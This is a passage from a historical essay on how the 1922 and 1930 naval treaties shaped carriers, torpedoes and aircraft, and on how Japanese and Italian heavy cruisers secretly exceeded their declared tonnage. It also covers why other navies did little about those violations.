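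These conversions gave Japan useful extra carriers in the first year of the war, but the United States soon overtook it without having prepared ships in this way. Tangredi counts 146 American carriers built during the war and 21 Japanese ones, although the American total depends on which ships are counted. Most of the American carriers were small escort carriers, some of them converted merchant ships. Others were built on cruiser hulls, each in two years or less.

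### Aircraft and land-based bombers

The treaties did not limit aircraft, so navies could replace the weapons on a capped carrier with better ones every few years. The *Akagi*, commissioned in 1927, first carried biplanes, and in 1941 it launched modern torpedo bombers against Pearl Harbor.

Japan also developed long-range bombers for its navy to fly from land. Mitsubishi's Type 96 bomber, which first flew in 1935, could travel more than 2,500 miles and carry a torpedo. Its main purpose was to attack an American fleet crossing the Pacific. In August 1937, Type 96 crews flew from Formosa to bomb targets in China.

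Such an aircraft needed no carrier and used up no treaty tonnage. The 1922 ban on new Pacific bases might have covered a naval airfield on Formosa, but it had expired by the time of these raids. On 10 December 1941, Type 96 and newer Type 1 bombers sank the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battle cruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. The *Repulse* was one of the 22 capital ships the 1922 treaty had let Britain keep.

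The treaties probably made this weapon more attractive to Japan because they kept its battle fleet smaller than the American one. But aircraft also gained range and speed because engines and airframes were improving in both civil and military aviation. Japan would have had good bombers by 1941 without any treaty, though perhaps not in the navy.

### The Type 93 torpedo

The torpedo is a clearer case, because Japan got far ahead of the other navies. An ordinary torpedo of the time burned fuel in compressed air. Air is only about a fifth oxygen, and the rest is mostly nitrogen, which doesn't help burn the fuel and leaves a trail of bubbles. A flask of pure oxygen holds nearly five times as much oxygen as a flask of air at the same pressure, so a torpedo carrying it can burn more fuel and run farther. Its exhaust is mainly steam and carbon dioxide, which dissolve in the sea and leave little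 trace.

Pure oxygen is dangerous because it can make oil or grease in the pipes explode. Rear Admiral Kaneji Kishimoto and Captain Toshihide Asakuma developed a working design between 1928 and 1932. Their torpedo started on ordinary air and gradually switched to oxygen. The navy called it the Type 93, and the American historian Samuel Eliot Morison later nicknamed it the Long Lance.

| Torpedo | In service | Range at high speed | Warhead |
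|---|---|---|---|
| 8th Year Type (Japan) | 1920 | 10,000 m at 38 knots | Up to 346 kg |
| Type 90 (Japan) | 1933 | 7,000 m at 46 knots | 400 kg |
| Type 93 (Japan) | 1933 | 22,000 m at 48–50 knots | 490 kg |
| Mark 17 (US) | 1944 | 16,500 m at 46 knots | 399 kg |

The Type 93 ran about three times as far as Japan's own air-driven Type 90, and slightly faster. At 34 to 36 knots it could reach 40,400 metres. According to Weapons and Warfare, it had three times the range of American torpedoes of the period and more than twice the range of Britain's Mark IX, with a charge about 50 per cent heavier than the Mark IX's. The site lists the charge as 1,210 pounds, but the table gives 490 kilograms (1,080 pounds), which would make it about a third heavier than the Mark IX's.

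The Type 93's long range was less useful than it might seem, because a torpedo fired at 22,000 metres took more than fourteen minutes to arrive, and a target that changed course in that time was usually safe. At shorter ranges and at night it was devastating, as the Allied losses at Savo Island in 1942 showed. Japanese cruisers also carried spare torpedoes, while other navies' ships usually had only one load. Carrying spares was risky. Off Samar in 1944, a bomb that just missed the cruiser *Suzuya* set off its torpedoes, and the ship sank.

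Japan's interest in heavy torpedoes predated the treaties, and its navy had adopted a 24-inch torpedo, larger than the 21-inch type common elsewhere, by 1920. But a navy with a smaller battle fleet had good reason to look for a way to sink battleships with cruisers and destroyers. Once the 1930 treaty capped cruisers and destroyers too, each one needed to do more damage.

Japan could also keep the Type 93 torpedo secret without breaking any rule, because the reports on new cruisers that the 1930 treaty required did not cover torpedoes. The United States learned the details of the Type 93 only around 1944, and then resumed work on the Mark 17, a long-range torpedo it had set aside in 1941.

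### Did the treaties speed up the carrier?

The historian John Kuehn argues that the treaties helped make the US Navy inventive. In Acquisition Talk's *Agents of Innovation with John Kuehn* (2019), a podcast about his books, he says that scarce resources forced the navy to innovate. It could not build new battleships or Pacific bases, so it turned to carriers, long-range submarines and floating dry docks. Pearlman (2010) finds the case convincing in *Agents of Innovation*, a review of Kuehn's book of the same name. Pearlman explains that officers took new ideas seriously because they could no longer count on having a bigger fleet than their opponents.

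Kuehn's own examples support part of this. U.S. Naval Institute's *Agents of Innovation* (2009), an interview with him, lists his book's three case studies as battleship modernisation, mobile bases and the flying-deck cruiser. The ban on Pacific bases clearly gave the navy a reason to develop floating docks. Nobody built the flying-deck cruiser, so it is evidence of what officers were willing to consider but not of a stronger fleet. Kuehn told the interviewer, Christopher Nelson, that his coverage was "episodic, not comprehensive".

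Tangredi adds that the limit was a political "godsend". Congress had shown no interest in a carrier fleet as large as 135,000 tons, but the navy could now ask for that much to keep up with the other powers. Congress was still slow to pay. When the treaties expired at the end of 1936, the *Ranger* was the only new American carrier in service. Some 54,500 tons, or 40 per cent of the American allowance, was unfinished or not yet begun, not counting the old *Langley*. A public works programme of 1933 paid for the *Yorktown* and the *Enterprise*, so unemployment was at least as important as the treaty in getting them built.

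Other navies also left tonnage unused. Italy was allowed 60,000 tons of carriers but built none, because its leaders expected to cover the Mediterranean from airfields on land. France had the same allowance and completed one carrier of about 22,000 tons. The limit had little effect on how fast either country developed carriers.

American interest in carriers also began before the treaty. In September 1918 the General Board asked for six carriers within six years, each with a 700-foot flight deck and a speed of 35 knots. The Secretary of the Navy put the plan aside a few weeks later. By the summer of 1919 the board was calling aircraft "an essential arm of the fleet", according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*. In 1925 Admiral William Sims, who had commanded American naval forces in Europe during the war, went further and called the fast carrier "the capital ship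 of the future" (quoted in *Carrier Evolution IV*).

Britain is harder to explain with Kuehn's argument. It had the same carrier allowance as the United States and started with more ships and more experience, yet van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, judges that carrier aviation succeeded in the US Navy and did less well in the Royal Navy. The treaty cannot explain this difference by itself. Britain's air force controlled the aircraft on its carriers for most of the period, while the US Navy controlled its own. Britain had also filled most of its allowance with early designs and conversions. Article VIII let it replace the oldest of these carriers at any time, but it did not lay down another until the *Ark Royal* in 1935.

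*Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987) describes two challenges that the British, American and Japanese navies faced after 1919. One was the arms treaties and smaller budgets, and the other was fitting new technology into their organisations. According to *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, Hone and Mandeles's later book with Norman Friedman emphasised American advances such as aircraft designed specially for carriers and war games at the Naval War College. A navy could design such aircraft and run war games with or without a tonnage limit.

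The treaty's most direct contribution was probably the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. The US Navy had thought of converting them before the conference, but without the treaty it would have had a strong reason to finish at least some of the class as battle cruisers. Because the treaty ruled that out, the navy had two very large carriers by 1927, when its own experts preferred small ones. The carrier limit eventually restrained Japan too. Japan laid down the 25,700-ton *Shōkaku* in December 1937, less than a year after the treaties expired, and the ship would not have fitted within its remaining treaty tonnage.

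## Japanese and Italian cruisers that exceeded the limits

Japan's eight nominally 10,000-ton cruisers and Italy's four Zara-class ships all displaced more than 10,000 tons when they entered service. The 1922 treaty made no exception for honest mistakes, so all twelve ships broke it, though the two navies did not always intend to.

A ship could exceed the limit through uncontrolled growth, an accepted excess or a planned false declaration. In uncontrolled growth, the ship comes out heavier than its designers calculated. The design calculations stay within the limit, and the excess appears only when someone weighs the parts or measures the finished ship. In an accepted excess, the navy finds out during construction that the ship will be too heavy and carries on anyway, so the excess appears in calculations made before completion. In a planned false declaration, the navy starts work already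 intending to declare a weight it knows to be wrong. Proving this requires a design figure from the navy itself, higher than the declared one, from before the keel was laid. One class of ships can fit more than one of these descriptions.

### Hiraga's design and the naval staff's additions

Japan proposed its first four cruisers of the new maximum size, the Myōkō class, in July 1922. The Naval General Staff, which set the requirements for new ships, asked for eight 200 mm (7.9-inch) guns, eight torpedo tubes, a speed of 35.5 knots and a range of 10,000 nautical miles.

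Yuzuru Hiraga, who had also designed the *Furutaka*, persuaded the staff to accept ten guns, a range of 8,000 miles and no torpedoes. The torpedo tubes would have been inside the hull above the engines, and according to Weapons and Warfare, he thought they would be as dangerous to the ship as to the enemy. The navy approved his design in late August 1923, about a week after the Washington treaty came into force. The design's standard displacement was exactly 10,000 tons, which left no margin for error.

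Hiraga was then in the United States from November 1923 to August 1924. While he was away, the navy's torpedo specialists persuaded the staff to put the tubes back, according to War Thunder Wiki's *Historical Background*, an article on a video game's website that draws on specialist books. The staff first asked for eight tubes and by 1925 wanted twelve. It also raised the number of anti-aircraft guns from four to six, and in 1928 the builders added deckhouses to house the larger crew.

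The staff calculated that these additions would raise the ship's trial displacement from 11,850 to 12,350 metric tons. Trial displacement, the measure the Japanese navy used, is the weight of a ship with about two-thirds of its fuel and other supplies on board. Since the original design was already at the treaty limit, Weapons and Warfare concludes that the staff knowingly exceeded it.

The first ship to enter service, the *Nachi*, had a trial displacement of 13,338 metric tons, nearly 1,000 more than even the revised figure. The extra guns and tubes account for some of this, but War Thunder Wiki says Japanese sources do not fully explain the rest. The crew had grown from a planned 704 to 792, but the added men and their belongings account for very little of the excess.

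Hiraga's own estimates may have been too low. The *Furutaka* had also finished about 1,000 tons over its planned weight, with no similar late change to explain it. If Hiraga made the same error with the larger Myōkō class, those ships would have exceeded the limit even without the torpedoes, though by less.

By the time the ships were finished, the Japanese navy knew they were overweight. It ran their speed trials at the 12,350 metric tons it had calculated, instead of the roughly 13,300 they displaced with the proper load. Even at this lighter weight, only the *Nachi* and the *Haguro* exceeded the designed speed of 35.5 knots.

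Hiraga's papers at the University of Tokyo also include a table comparing the planned and completed weights of the 10,000-ton class, *一万噸級計画完成重量比較表 4.12.20*. The numbers are apparently a Japanese calendar date, 20 December 1929. Another record, *壱万噸巡洋艦完成重量比較表*, compares the cruisers' completed weights without engines and weapons, which suggests that someone was looking for the excess weight in the hull and fittings. Japan signed the London treaty four months after the date on the first table, and its quota counted each of these ships at 10,000 tons.

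The Myōkō class therefore began as a lawful design. About a third of its eventual excess weight was accepted, and the rest was mostly uncontrolled growth. Japan counted the ships at a false weight in 1930, but the record contains no evidence that it planned to do so in 1923.

### Converting a trial figure to a standard one

Standard displacement leaves out fuel and reserve boiler water but counts all provisions and stores, so to convert a Japanese trial figure one has to calculate

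standard = trial − fuel and reserve boiler water on board + missing provisions and stores,

and then divide by 1.016 to turn metric tons into the treaty's long tons.

The original Myōkō design provides a check on the method. Its trial displacement was 11,850 metric tons, which is 1,690 more than its standard displacement of 10,160 metric tons (10,000 long tons). Navypedia's *Nachi heavy cruisers (1928–1929)* lists 2,470 tons of oil for the ships, two-thirds of which is about 1,650 tons. Fuel therefore accounts for nearly the whole difference, and the other corrections almost cancel out.

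Subtracting the same 1,690 tons from the *Nachi*'s 13,338 leaves 11,648 metric tons, or about 11,460 long tons. Weapons and Warfare gives about 11,250, which seems to come from increasing 10,000 tons by about 12.5 percent, the amount by which the ship exceeded its design displacement on trials. That method gives too low a figure because it assumes the fuel grew in proportion to the ship.

Navypedia's figure is lower still, at 10,980 tons. It almost exactly matches the treaty's 10,000 tons plus the unplanned growth of about 985 tons, without the 500 tons that the staff had added on purpose, though this may be a coincidence. Published figures also differ because some writers confuse metric and long tons, and because ships of the same class did not all weigh the same.

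Much of the English-language writing on these weights draws on one book, *Japanese Cruisers of the Pacific War* (1997) by Eric Lacroix and Linton Wells, who spent half a century collecting details of the ships. War Thunder Wiki lists it as a source. Weapons and Warfare names no sources, but its figures for the *Nachi* are within a few tons of War Thunder Wiki's, so the two are probably not independent. The trial displacements are the most reliable figures, and every standard displacement for the class depends on a conversion. An excess of 1,250 tons per ship is a reasonable middle estimate.

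The excess later grew. Between 1934 and 1936, while the treaties were still in force, the navy gave the *Myōkō* heavier anti-aircraft guns, new catapults and larger bulges. It also strengthened the hull after the typhoon of 1935. By September 1936 the trial displacement was 14,502 metric tons, which converts to a standard displacement of roughly 12,600 long tons. Some of the work made the ship safer, but the navy added the new guns and catapults deliberately.

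### The Takao class

Japan laid down four more heavy cruisers, the Takao class, between April 1927 and December 1928. Their planned standard displacement was 9,850 tons, so this time the designers had left a margin of 150 tons under the treaty limit. Lacroix and Wells put the finished ships at 11,350 tons, 1,500 more than planned. Many parts were heavier than expected, but much of the excess remains unexplained.

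The Takao class's excess weight appears to have been unplanned, since the plans were within the limit. But the designers were careless to allow only 150 tons for error, because the *Furutaka* had turned out 1,000 tons too heavy in 1926, before the first Takao was laid down. They could not have learned much from the *Nachi*, which entered service eight days before work started on the last of the four Takaos.

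By 1932, when the Takao-class cruisers were finished, Japan could no longer claim not to know that its cruisers were over the limit. The 1930 treaty required it to report the standard displacement of each new cruiser within a month of completion, and its quota had room for these ships only if they displaced 10,000 tons each.

### The *Mogami*'s 8,500 tons

The *Mogami* was different because its false tonnage figure came before its design. The naval staff chose about 8,500 tons so that six ships would fit into Japan's light cruiser allowance, then asked for more than a ship of that size could carry.

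The design had reached 9,500 tons in 1931. Japan laid the keel on 27 October of that year and had a month under the treaty to report the displacement, so the 8,500 tons it declared was already about 1,000 tons below the navy's own estimate. The staff may at first have hoped that welding would save enough weight, but it went ahead after its designers had failed to reach the target. This is strong evidence that the false declaration was planned. The British navy's chief designer doubted the published figure in 1935.

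The ship then grew as well. Its planned standard displacement was 9,500 tons, but a commonly quoted figure from its trials is 11,169 tons. This must be close to the standard displacement, without fuel, because Navypedia gives the *Mogami* a full load of 13,758 metric tons, with up to 2,302 tons of oil. Subtracting the oil leaves 11,456 metric tons, or about 11,280 long tons, and subtracting reserve boiler water would lower that slightly.

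On that reading, the *Mogami* was about 2,700 tons over its declared weight, and the navy had expected 1,000 tons of that excess. The ship was also nearly 1,200 tons over the 10,000-ton maximum for any cruiser, though the 1931 design would have been within that limit.

### Italy's Zara class and Britain's Kents

The Italian navy knowingly exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. While its first treaty cruisers, the fast and lightly armoured Trento class, were still under construction, some senior officers decided that they needed a better-protected ship. They asked for one with the same eight 8-inch guns, a speed of at least 32 knots and a belt 200 mm thick. The designers soon found that they could not fit all this within the limit.

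The naval command agreed to let the new ships exceed the limit but told the designers to save weight wherever they could. They reduced the belt to 150 mm, left out the torpedo tubes, and used two propellers instead of four. Even so, the four ships displaced between 11,326 and 11,712 tons, at least 1,300 tons over the limit. The *Fiume* was the lightest and the *Gorizia* the heaviest. British inspectors discovered the *Gorizia*'s excess weight at Gibraltar in 1936.

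Italy finished the design in 1928 and laid down the first ship in 1929, so the command knew about the excess before construction began, but it still presented the ships as lawful 10,000-ton cruisers. The false declaration was therefore planned, as with the *Mogami*, though the Italian motive was simpler. Italy had no limit on total cruiser tonnage, so it gained only better armour on each ship from the false figure, not extra ships.

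Some British cruisers may also have slightly exceeded the limit. *New 1/350 kits from Trumpeter* (SpurnWater71, d6mst0 and colleagues, 2019), a discussion on a ship-modelling forum, quotes an estimate by the naval historian H. Trevor Lenton. He estimated HMS *Kent*'s standard displacement at about 10,600 tons from her full load of 14,197 tons, and thought that none of the ships of this type stayed within the limit.

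This claim is hard to assess at second hand. The Kents were designed for less than 9,900 tons and displaced a little over 13,400 fully loaded when new, so a full load of 14,197 tons probably describes the ship after the refits of the late 1930s, when Britain added armour and aircraft equipment. Lenton's remarks fit that later date, because he doubted that the Admiralty ever told the government about the excess when war was close and there was more urgent work to do.

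The navy did try to limit the growth by removing a deck from the rear of the *Cumberland* and the *Suffolk* in 1935 and 1936 to offset the weight of new hangars, according to the same discussion. The British excess is best described as growth during refits, perhaps with some acceptance towards the end. Even on Lenton's estimate, it was about half that of the Japanese ships.

The table compares the six classes in long tons of standard displacement. The third column gives the weight each navy expected before its ships were finished.

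| Class | Official figure | Expected by the navy | Actual | Main kind of excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furutaka (Japan) | 7,100 | 7,100 | 8,100 | Uncontrolled growth, within the per-ship limit |
| Myōkō (Japan) | 10,000 | About 10,500 | 10,980–11,460 | Accepted excess, then uncontrolled growth |
| Takao (Japan) | 10,000 | 9,850 | 11,350 | Uncontrolled growth |
| Mogami (Japan) | 8,500 | 9,500 | About 11,170 | Planned false declaration, then uncontrolled growth |
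| Zara (Italy) | 10,000 | More than 10,000 | 11,326–11,712 | Planned false declaration |
| Kent (Britain) | 9,750–9,870 | 9,750–9,870 | About 10,600, probably after refit | Growth during refits |

### What the excess was worth

Japan's heavy cruiser quota of 108,400 tons covered four ships declared at 7,100 tons and eight at 10,000. If each of the eight was 1,250 tons too heavy, the total excess was

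8 × 1,250 = 10,000 tons,

which is the treaty allowance for one more heavy cruiser.

The four smaller ships did not break the 10,000-ton limit, but their tonnage counted towards the quota. If the other three were as overweight as the *Furutaka*, the four ships bring the total excess to 14,000 tons and the real tonnage of the twelve cruisers to 122,400. No single cruiser in the group displaced 14,000 tons, so Japan would have had to give up two ships to get back under 108,400.

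Japan's 122,400 tons of heavy cruisers equalled 68 per cent of the 180,000 tons allowed to the United States. The Japanese navy had demanded 70 per cent, and its government had accepted 60. By weight, the overloaded ships gave the navy most of the difference. It is much less clear that they gave it 68 per cent of the fighting power. The negotiators had also fitted the quota to Japan's fleet as they understood it, and nobody can know what they would have agreed to if they had seen the true weights.

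Understating the weight of the Mogami class let Japan fit more ships within its treaty allowance. Six ships at the declared weights used 50,900 tons. Japan could have built only five at the 9,500 tons the navy expected, and only four at 11,169 tons. But the treaty total applied to ships in service at the end of 1936, when only the *Mogami* and the *Mikuma* had been completed. Together they were about 5,300 tons over their declared weight. The false declaration was therefore more useful for starting the other hulls without an argument than for meeting the 1936 total.

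Comparing the oversized cruisers with ships that obeyed the treaty exaggerates the advantage of exceeding the limit. A Myōkō displaced nearly a quarter more than the American *Pensacola*, which had as many 8-inch guns and a belt of similar thickness, but about 900 tons of that difference was weight the treaty allowed and the American designers had not used.

### What the weight bought

Japan's designers planned for about 500 of the 1,250 extra tons and discovered the rest afterwards, so Japan gained far less than the full weight could have provided. By rough estimates for other treaty cruisers, 1,250 tons was enough for three or four more knots, or for about five more two-gun turrets with everything that goes under them.

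The excess weight of the Myōkō class went into the torpedo tubes, two anti-aircraft guns and more living space. It added no heavy guns, since all ten were already in Hiraga's treaty-compliant design. It also did not make the ships unusually well armoured. Navypedia gives them 2,052 tons of armour, about 600 tons less than the French *Algérie* had on roughly 10,000 tons, though the *Algérie* was more than four knots slower and had two fewer heavy guns. The Japanese turrets had only 25 mm plates, which would stop splinters but not even a 6-inch shell.

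The extra weight made the armour less useful because it pushed the belt down into the water. According to Weapons and Warfare, the ships floated almost four feet deeper than planned, which left six feet of the belt above the waterline amidships and only one foot at its ends. In a rough sea, water could enter through damage above the belt.

The excess weight alone probably does not account for all four feet. A hull about 200 metres long and 19 wide, with narrow ends, sinks roughly one metre for every 2,600 metric tons added. The *Nachi* exceeded its original design by 1,488 tons, which should have lowered it by a little under two feet. The four-foot figure may come from comparing the ship at different loads. Even two feet is a serious loss on a belt that was eleven and a half feet high beside the engines and about six and a half beside the magazines.

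On the Takao class, some of the weight went into a very large bridge tower, which reduced stability because it was high up. The navy also wanted the main guns to fire at aircraft, and on three of the ships they could rise to 70 degrees. But the crew had to lower the barrels to 5 degrees to reload, so the guns fired slowly at high angles. The armor belt protecting the magazines, up to 127 mm thick, was a more useful improvement. The *Mogami* needed still more weight after completion, mainly to correct the original design's lack of stability and strength.

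Italy gained the most from its excess tonnage because it chose in advance where to use it. The Zaras had about three times the armour of the Trentos and were among the best-protected heavy cruisers of the 1930s. They were also slightly faster than the *Algérie* and had a belt 40 mm thicker. A belt long enough to cover the magazines weighed nearly 200 tons per inch of thickness, so the extra 40 mm added about 300 tons. Thick plates on the turrets and on the armoured tubes beneath them accounted for some of the remaining excess.

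The Italian cruisers' armour was meant to stop cruiser shells, but it made little difference in their worst battle. Off Cape Matapan in March 1941, a British aircraft disabled the *Pola* with a torpedo. The *Zara* and the *Fiume* went back to protect it and met three British battleships at close range in the dark. All three cruisers sank, and more than 1,900 men died.

In the battle of the Java Sea on 27 February 1942, the *Nachi* and the *Haguro* achieved little with long-range gunfire, but late in the evening they fired twelve torpedoes and sank the Dutch cruisers *De Ruyter* and *Java*. The torpedo specialists had been right that such ships should carry torpedoes, though Hiraga had been right to oppose putting them in the hull. By the time of the battle, the navy had removed the original tubes from the hulls because enemy fire could set off the torpedoes, and had installed better-protected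 tubes away from the most vulnerable parts of the ship.

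## How the violations were noticed and why little was done

Neither treaty let a navy inspect another country's ships. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of interwar agreements, found no sign that the naval negotiators had considered an inspection body. Each government declared the weight of its own ships. The others relied on its good faith and on what their naval attachés, the officers at their embassies, could find out.

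### What a navy had to declare

The 1922 treaty required countries to declare details only of their capital ships and carriers. In July 1924 Commander Bellairs, a member of Parliament, asked Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald to circulate the details Japan had supplied under the treaty about its naval expansion. MacDonald replied that countries had to supply details only for those two types, according to Hansard (1924). Bellairs also asked about a Japanese cruiser that the 1923 earthquake had damaged during construction, and MacDonald saw no reason to think its design had changed much. Around that time Japan's naval staff was putting torpedo tubes back into the Myōkō class, a change the treaty did not require Japan to declare.

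Article 10 of the 1930 treaty, in the text on NavWeaps, extended the duty to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Within a month of laying a keel, a navy had to report:

- the date and the type of vessel
- its standard displacement, in both long and metric tons
- its length at the waterline and its greatest beam, or width, at or below the waterline
- its mean draught, the average depth of the hull below the waterline, at standard displacement
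- the calibre of its largest gun

Under Article 10 of the 1930 London treaty, a government had to send the same particulars again within a month of a ship's completion. It did not have to report speed, engine power, armour, fuel or the number of guns. Article 10 never applied to the Myōkō class, which Japan had finished before the treaty came into force. The article also did not require a new report after a refit, and the *Myōkō* gained more than 1,000 tons in the mid-1930s without one. The 1936 treaty required governments to report speed and armament as well, but Japan did not sign it.

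### Checking a declaration with arithmetic

A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, so an outsider can estimate its weight from the size of the hull below the waterline. Length, beam and draught define a box around that part of the hull. Because the hull narrows towards its ends and its keel, it fills only part of the box, and naval architects call this share the block coefficient. A ton of seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet. With the dimensions in feet,

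displacement in tons = length × beam × draught × block coefficient ÷ 35.

A US Navy recognition sheet, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), gives the *Mogami* a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches and a mean draught of 14 feet 9 inches. These are probably the dimensions Japan had declared. A box with these dimensions would hold about 555,200 cubic feet, or 15,860 tons, of seawater.

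The block coefficient has to be assumed. For comparison, the dimensions and full-load weight in Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* imply about 0.52 for that ship. A coefficient of 0.54 for the *Mogami* gives

630 × 59.75 × 14.75 × 0.54 ÷ 35 = about 8,570 tons,

which is within 70 tons of the 8,500 that Japan declared. The false declaration therefore passed the test. Presumably someone had worked the draught out from the false tonnage, so the two figures agreed.

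An outsider would have needed to know the real draught and would still have had to guess the coefficient. The table shows how much each affects the answer.

| Draught | Coefficient 0.50 | Coefficient 0.54 | Coefficient 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 ft 9 in | 7,930 tons | 8,570 tons | 9,200 tons |
| 16 ft | 8,600 tons | 9,290 tons | 9,980 tons |
| 18 ft | 9,680 tons | 10,450 tons | 11,230 tons |

Draught was the easiest dimension to falsify. To hide 1,000 tons by misreporting the length, Japan would have had to understate it by more than 70 feet, and anyone with a good photograph could have caught that. Hiding the same tonnage in the beam would have required understating it by about seven feet.

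A much smaller error in draught was enough to hide extra weight. How far extra weight sinks a ship depends on the hull's area at the waterline. If the *Mogami*'s hull filled 70 per cent of the rectangle enclosing it at the waterline, each extra inch of draught meant about 63 more tons. An error of 16 inches would therefore have hidden the 1,000 tons by which Japan's 1931 declaration fell short of its own navy's estimate.

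Even a correct measurement of the draught might not have settled the matter. Warships Research's *Japanese heavy cruiser Mogami harassed* (2017) cites an item in the July 1937 *Proceedings* that put the ship's draught at 18 feet. The extra 39 inches add about 2,450 tons, for a total of nearly 11,000, close to the ship's real weight. But the treaty figure left out fuel, and the *Mogami* could carry about 2,270 long tons of oil. A ship of the same shape that really weighed 8,500 tons without fuel would have drawn about 17 feet 9 inches with full tanks. An observer who saw the *Mogami* at 18 feet would also have needed to know how much oil was on board to tell whether the ship was overweight.

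### What the other navies found out

The admiralties seldom complained about a lack of information, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The exception was the Pacific islands that Japan governed under a League of Nations mandate, where the 1922 treaty banned fortifications. Japan let no foreign naval officers and only a few civilians tour the islands. American officers at first scorned the idea of inspection but gradually came to want it.

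For cruisers, an attaché could collect published figures, talk to Japanese officers and look at ships in harbour. Photographs also helped, such as the one in Military Wiki's *Japanese cruiser Mogami (1934)* of the ship on its trials in 1935. Such a picture shows the guns, the hull's length and its height above the water, but not its depth below.

A naval architect could also judge whether a ship's visible equipment would fit within its declared weight. When naval intelligence gave the *Mogami*'s published displacement to Britain's chief naval designer, the Director of Naval Construction, he reportedly answered that the Japanese "must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying."

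That is the wording on Military Wiki, which gives neither his name nor a date. Other online versions date the remark to 1935, or attribute it to an unnamed British engineer explaining why Britain could not match the Japanese. The retellings trace back to one another rather than to an Admiralty paper, so the exact words are doubtful. The judgement is still believable, because engines of 152,000 horsepower, at British weights, would have made up more than a third of the weight of an 8,500-ton ship.

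He could make that calculation only if he knew the engine power, which Article 10 did not require Japan to report. In October 1942 the American recognition sheet still listed the class at 90,000 horsepower. At the same British rate, engines of that power would weigh about 1,850 tons instead of 3,100. Anyone who used the American figure would have underestimated the machinery's weight by more than 1,200 tons, and the false displacement would have looked more reasonable.

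The same sheet lists the *Mogami* at "8,500 tons (official)" and 14,000 tons "estimated". The estimate is poor evidence of what the ship weighed under the treaty, because Japan had rebuilt and rearmed it by 1942. Military Wiki gives a final displacement of 13,670 tons, which probably includes some fuel.

The American estimate was thus close to the weight of the rebuilt ship, but the sheet listed it beside the old draught of 14 feet 9 inches. At 14,000 tons, the underwater hull would have to fill 88 per cent of a box with the same length, beam and draught, more like a barge than a cruiser. The Americans had evidently revised the weight but not the dimensions. The sheet also listed 21-inch torpedo tubes, which were too small for Japan's 24-inch torpedoes.

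### What the codebreakers read

Britain had a better source on Japan's plans for the 1930 conference. Its codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, intercepted the delegations' messages as they passed through London. Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* describes a file of 397 decrypted telegrams. The agency could read almost all the Japanese codes but had only partial success with the American ones. France and Italy sent many of their most important messages by diplomatic bag.

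The two Japanese telegrams he prints are about ratios and tactics. In the first, the navy's headquarters told its delegates to hold out for 70 per cent. In the second, the delegation advised the foreign minister that it could not get much more than the compromise on offer. Neither gives a ship's true weight, and delegates arguing about quotas had little reason to include it. Britain learned from the decrypts how small a quota Japan would accept, but not that the ships Japan was counting were too heavy.

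Timing also limited their use. The codebreakers read the delegation's telegram in five days, but the navy's took them about five weeks, probably because it used a stronger cipher, and by then the three delegations had agreed on a compromise.

### The *Gorizia* at Gibraltar

Britain got its best evidence by accident. In August 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was off Spain during the civil war when aviation fuel exploded on board and blew out parts of the bow. The ship had to put in at Gibraltar, a British base, for emergency repairs. According to Last Stand on Zombie Island, dockyard workers and naval staff could easily tell that it was far too heavy.

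To set a ship down on blocks, a dockyard needs to know its weight and the shape of its bottom. The repair therefore gave the British the *Gorizia*'s true hull shape and how heavily it was loaded, which outside observers of the *Mogami* did not know. By the method used for the *Mogami*, the *Gorizia*'s excess of about 1,700 tons would have made it sit about two feet deeper than a lawful cruiser of the same shape.

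The discovery did not lead the Americans to correct their figures for all Italian cruisers. In June 1943 another recognition sheet, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Bolzano* (1943), still listed that 8-inch cruiser at 10,000 tons. The ship's own dimensions suggest a higher figure. With a waterline length of 637 feet 6 inches, a beam of 67 feet 7 inches, a maximum draught of 20 feet 9 inches and a block coefficient of 0.52, it would have weighed about 13,300 tons when loaded. The *Gorizia*'s load of fuel and water was about 2,600 tons. If the *Bolzano* carried the same, its standard displacement was about 10,700 tons. This estimate is too rough to prove a violation, but it was a reason to doubt the official figure.

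### Why no formal complaint followed

Neither Britain nor the United States formally complained about the cruisers. We have to infer their reasons mostly from their circumstances.

One reason little was done was that the proof was weak. Before 1936 a British minister could have said that the published figures for Japanese cruisers looked improbable, but not how far off they were. Japan could have blamed a deep draught on fuel and denied the rest, and the treaty gave nobody the right to check. The evidence on the *Gorizia* was stronger because British staff had handled the ship themselves.

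Britain and the United States also had figures that Japan could question. The Americans had left 3,000 tons of protection out of the declared weight of each of the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. A dispute about Japanese cruisers would have given Japan a reason to raise this omission.

Britain may also have stayed silent to protect its intelligence sources. During the 1930 conference the Foreign Office told American officials what it had learned about the Japanese navy's position, but not how it had learned this. A year later Herbert Yardley, who had led the American codebreakers, published a book revealing that they had read Japan's telegrams in 1921. The historian John Ferris, in a commentary published with Webster's, thinks this helped discredit the Washington treaty in Japan. A public complaint based on secret messages could have done the same damage and prompted Japan to change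 its codes. But this explains the silence about the cruisers only if Britain had secret evidence of their weight, and the two published telegrams contain none.

The treaties also did not let a government respond to a Japanese violation by building some extra cruiser tonnage of its own. The escalator clause of 1930 did not cover building by Japan, because Japan had accepted that treaty's tonnage totals. Article XXI of the 1922 treaty let a government ask for a conference if a change of circumstances affected its security. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explains that, by tradition, a violation released the other parties from such a treaty once they detected it. A government that proved a Japanese violation could therefore protest, call a conference or abandon the treaty.

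Britain and the United States would have lost more than they gained by abandoning the treaty. Japanese heavy cruisers exceeded their legal weight by about an eighth, but the treaties limited Japan to a much smaller force of battleships and carriers than either country had. Britain valued the limits enough that in August 1939 some Admiralty officials still wanted to keep parts of the later agreements in force during a war with Germany.

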